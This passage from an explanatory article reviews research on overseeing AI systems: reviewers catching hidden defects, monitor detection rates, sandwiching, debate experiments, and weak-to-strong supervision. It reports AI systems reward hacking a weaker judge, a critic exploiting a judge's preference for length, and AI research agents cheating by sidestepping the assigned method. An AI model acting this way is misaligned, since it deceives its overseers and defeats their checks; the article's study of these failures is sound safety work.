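Skill and time both seemed to matter. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

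The system's overall detection rate therefore depends on how well reviewers recognise flagged items. If a monitor flags 90% of bad items and reviewers confirm 95% of those, as in the image example, the system catches about 86%. If reviewers recognise only 39%, it catches about 35%. Reviewers warned by a monitor would probably do better than 39%, since the participants had no warning. But reviewers could start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong, and a reviewer who can't find the defect may dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm.

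### Can AI help people judge?

One possible remedy is to let people question an AI system about the work they are judging. Bowman and colleagues tested such methods with an approach called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and researchers check those answers against experts' judgments or an existing answer key.

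In their experiment, people answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to read. With a chatbot's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. But the results cover only eight participants. The researchers left out two others who had done much better than the rest without help.

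Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right after longer conversations with the chatbot. They suggest that participants may have done well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the AI doesn't.

The same researchers then ran two studies of their own, telling participants that the AI was usually but not always right. In one, 192 people judged difficult questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. In the other, everyone could research the model's answers online, and one group also received the model's advice on how to check them. Neither form of help improved results overall, though reading both arguments helped when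 the model was wrong. In the second study, online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

#### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope each system will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. They often compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a single AI adviser that may be defending the wrong answer.

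*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and about half the judges started with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

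The gain from debate is encouraging, but with only two possible answers, guessing would have been right half the time. After the debate, about two in five people still chose the wrong answer. Groups using weighted votes did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

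AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after debates about COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges. These findings are compatible because an AI judge can be more accurate than a person and still benefit little from the debate.

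### Training strong models with weaker judges

Companies could also use debate while training a model, with an older and weaker model as the judge. The danger is that the stronger model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. In image moderation, people who upload illegal pictures may try to fool the classifier, but training doesn't normally reward the source of the pictures for fooling it.

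*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. A Gemini model wrote solutions, a second copy criticised them, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether each solution was correct. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it got better at persuading the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and fell much less as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because on tasks with no answer key, developers wouldn't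 know when accuracy had peaked.

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. In early trials with no limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The judge could also solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so they were not far beyond its ability.

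Oversight may be harder when the AI system is much more capable than its overseer. Engels and colleagues tested four forms of oversight in 2025, including debate. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

A weaker model can also act as a teacher, by giving a stronger one example answers to learn from. Researchers measure the result as the share of the performance gap recovered:

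share recovered = (strong model after teaching − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's best − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 75% after the teaching means the strong model has recovered 0.75 of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving existing teaching methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents then searched for better methods for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

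The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they had not worked on, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that this was an early trial of a single method. Still, a method that works on two small models may not work on the large ones that companies most need to supervise.

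Some of the agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to predict whether code worked, another agent ran the code instead. The researchers still understood what the agents had done, so they were able to disqualify these entries. Anthropic warns that later systems may produce research that is much harder for people to check.
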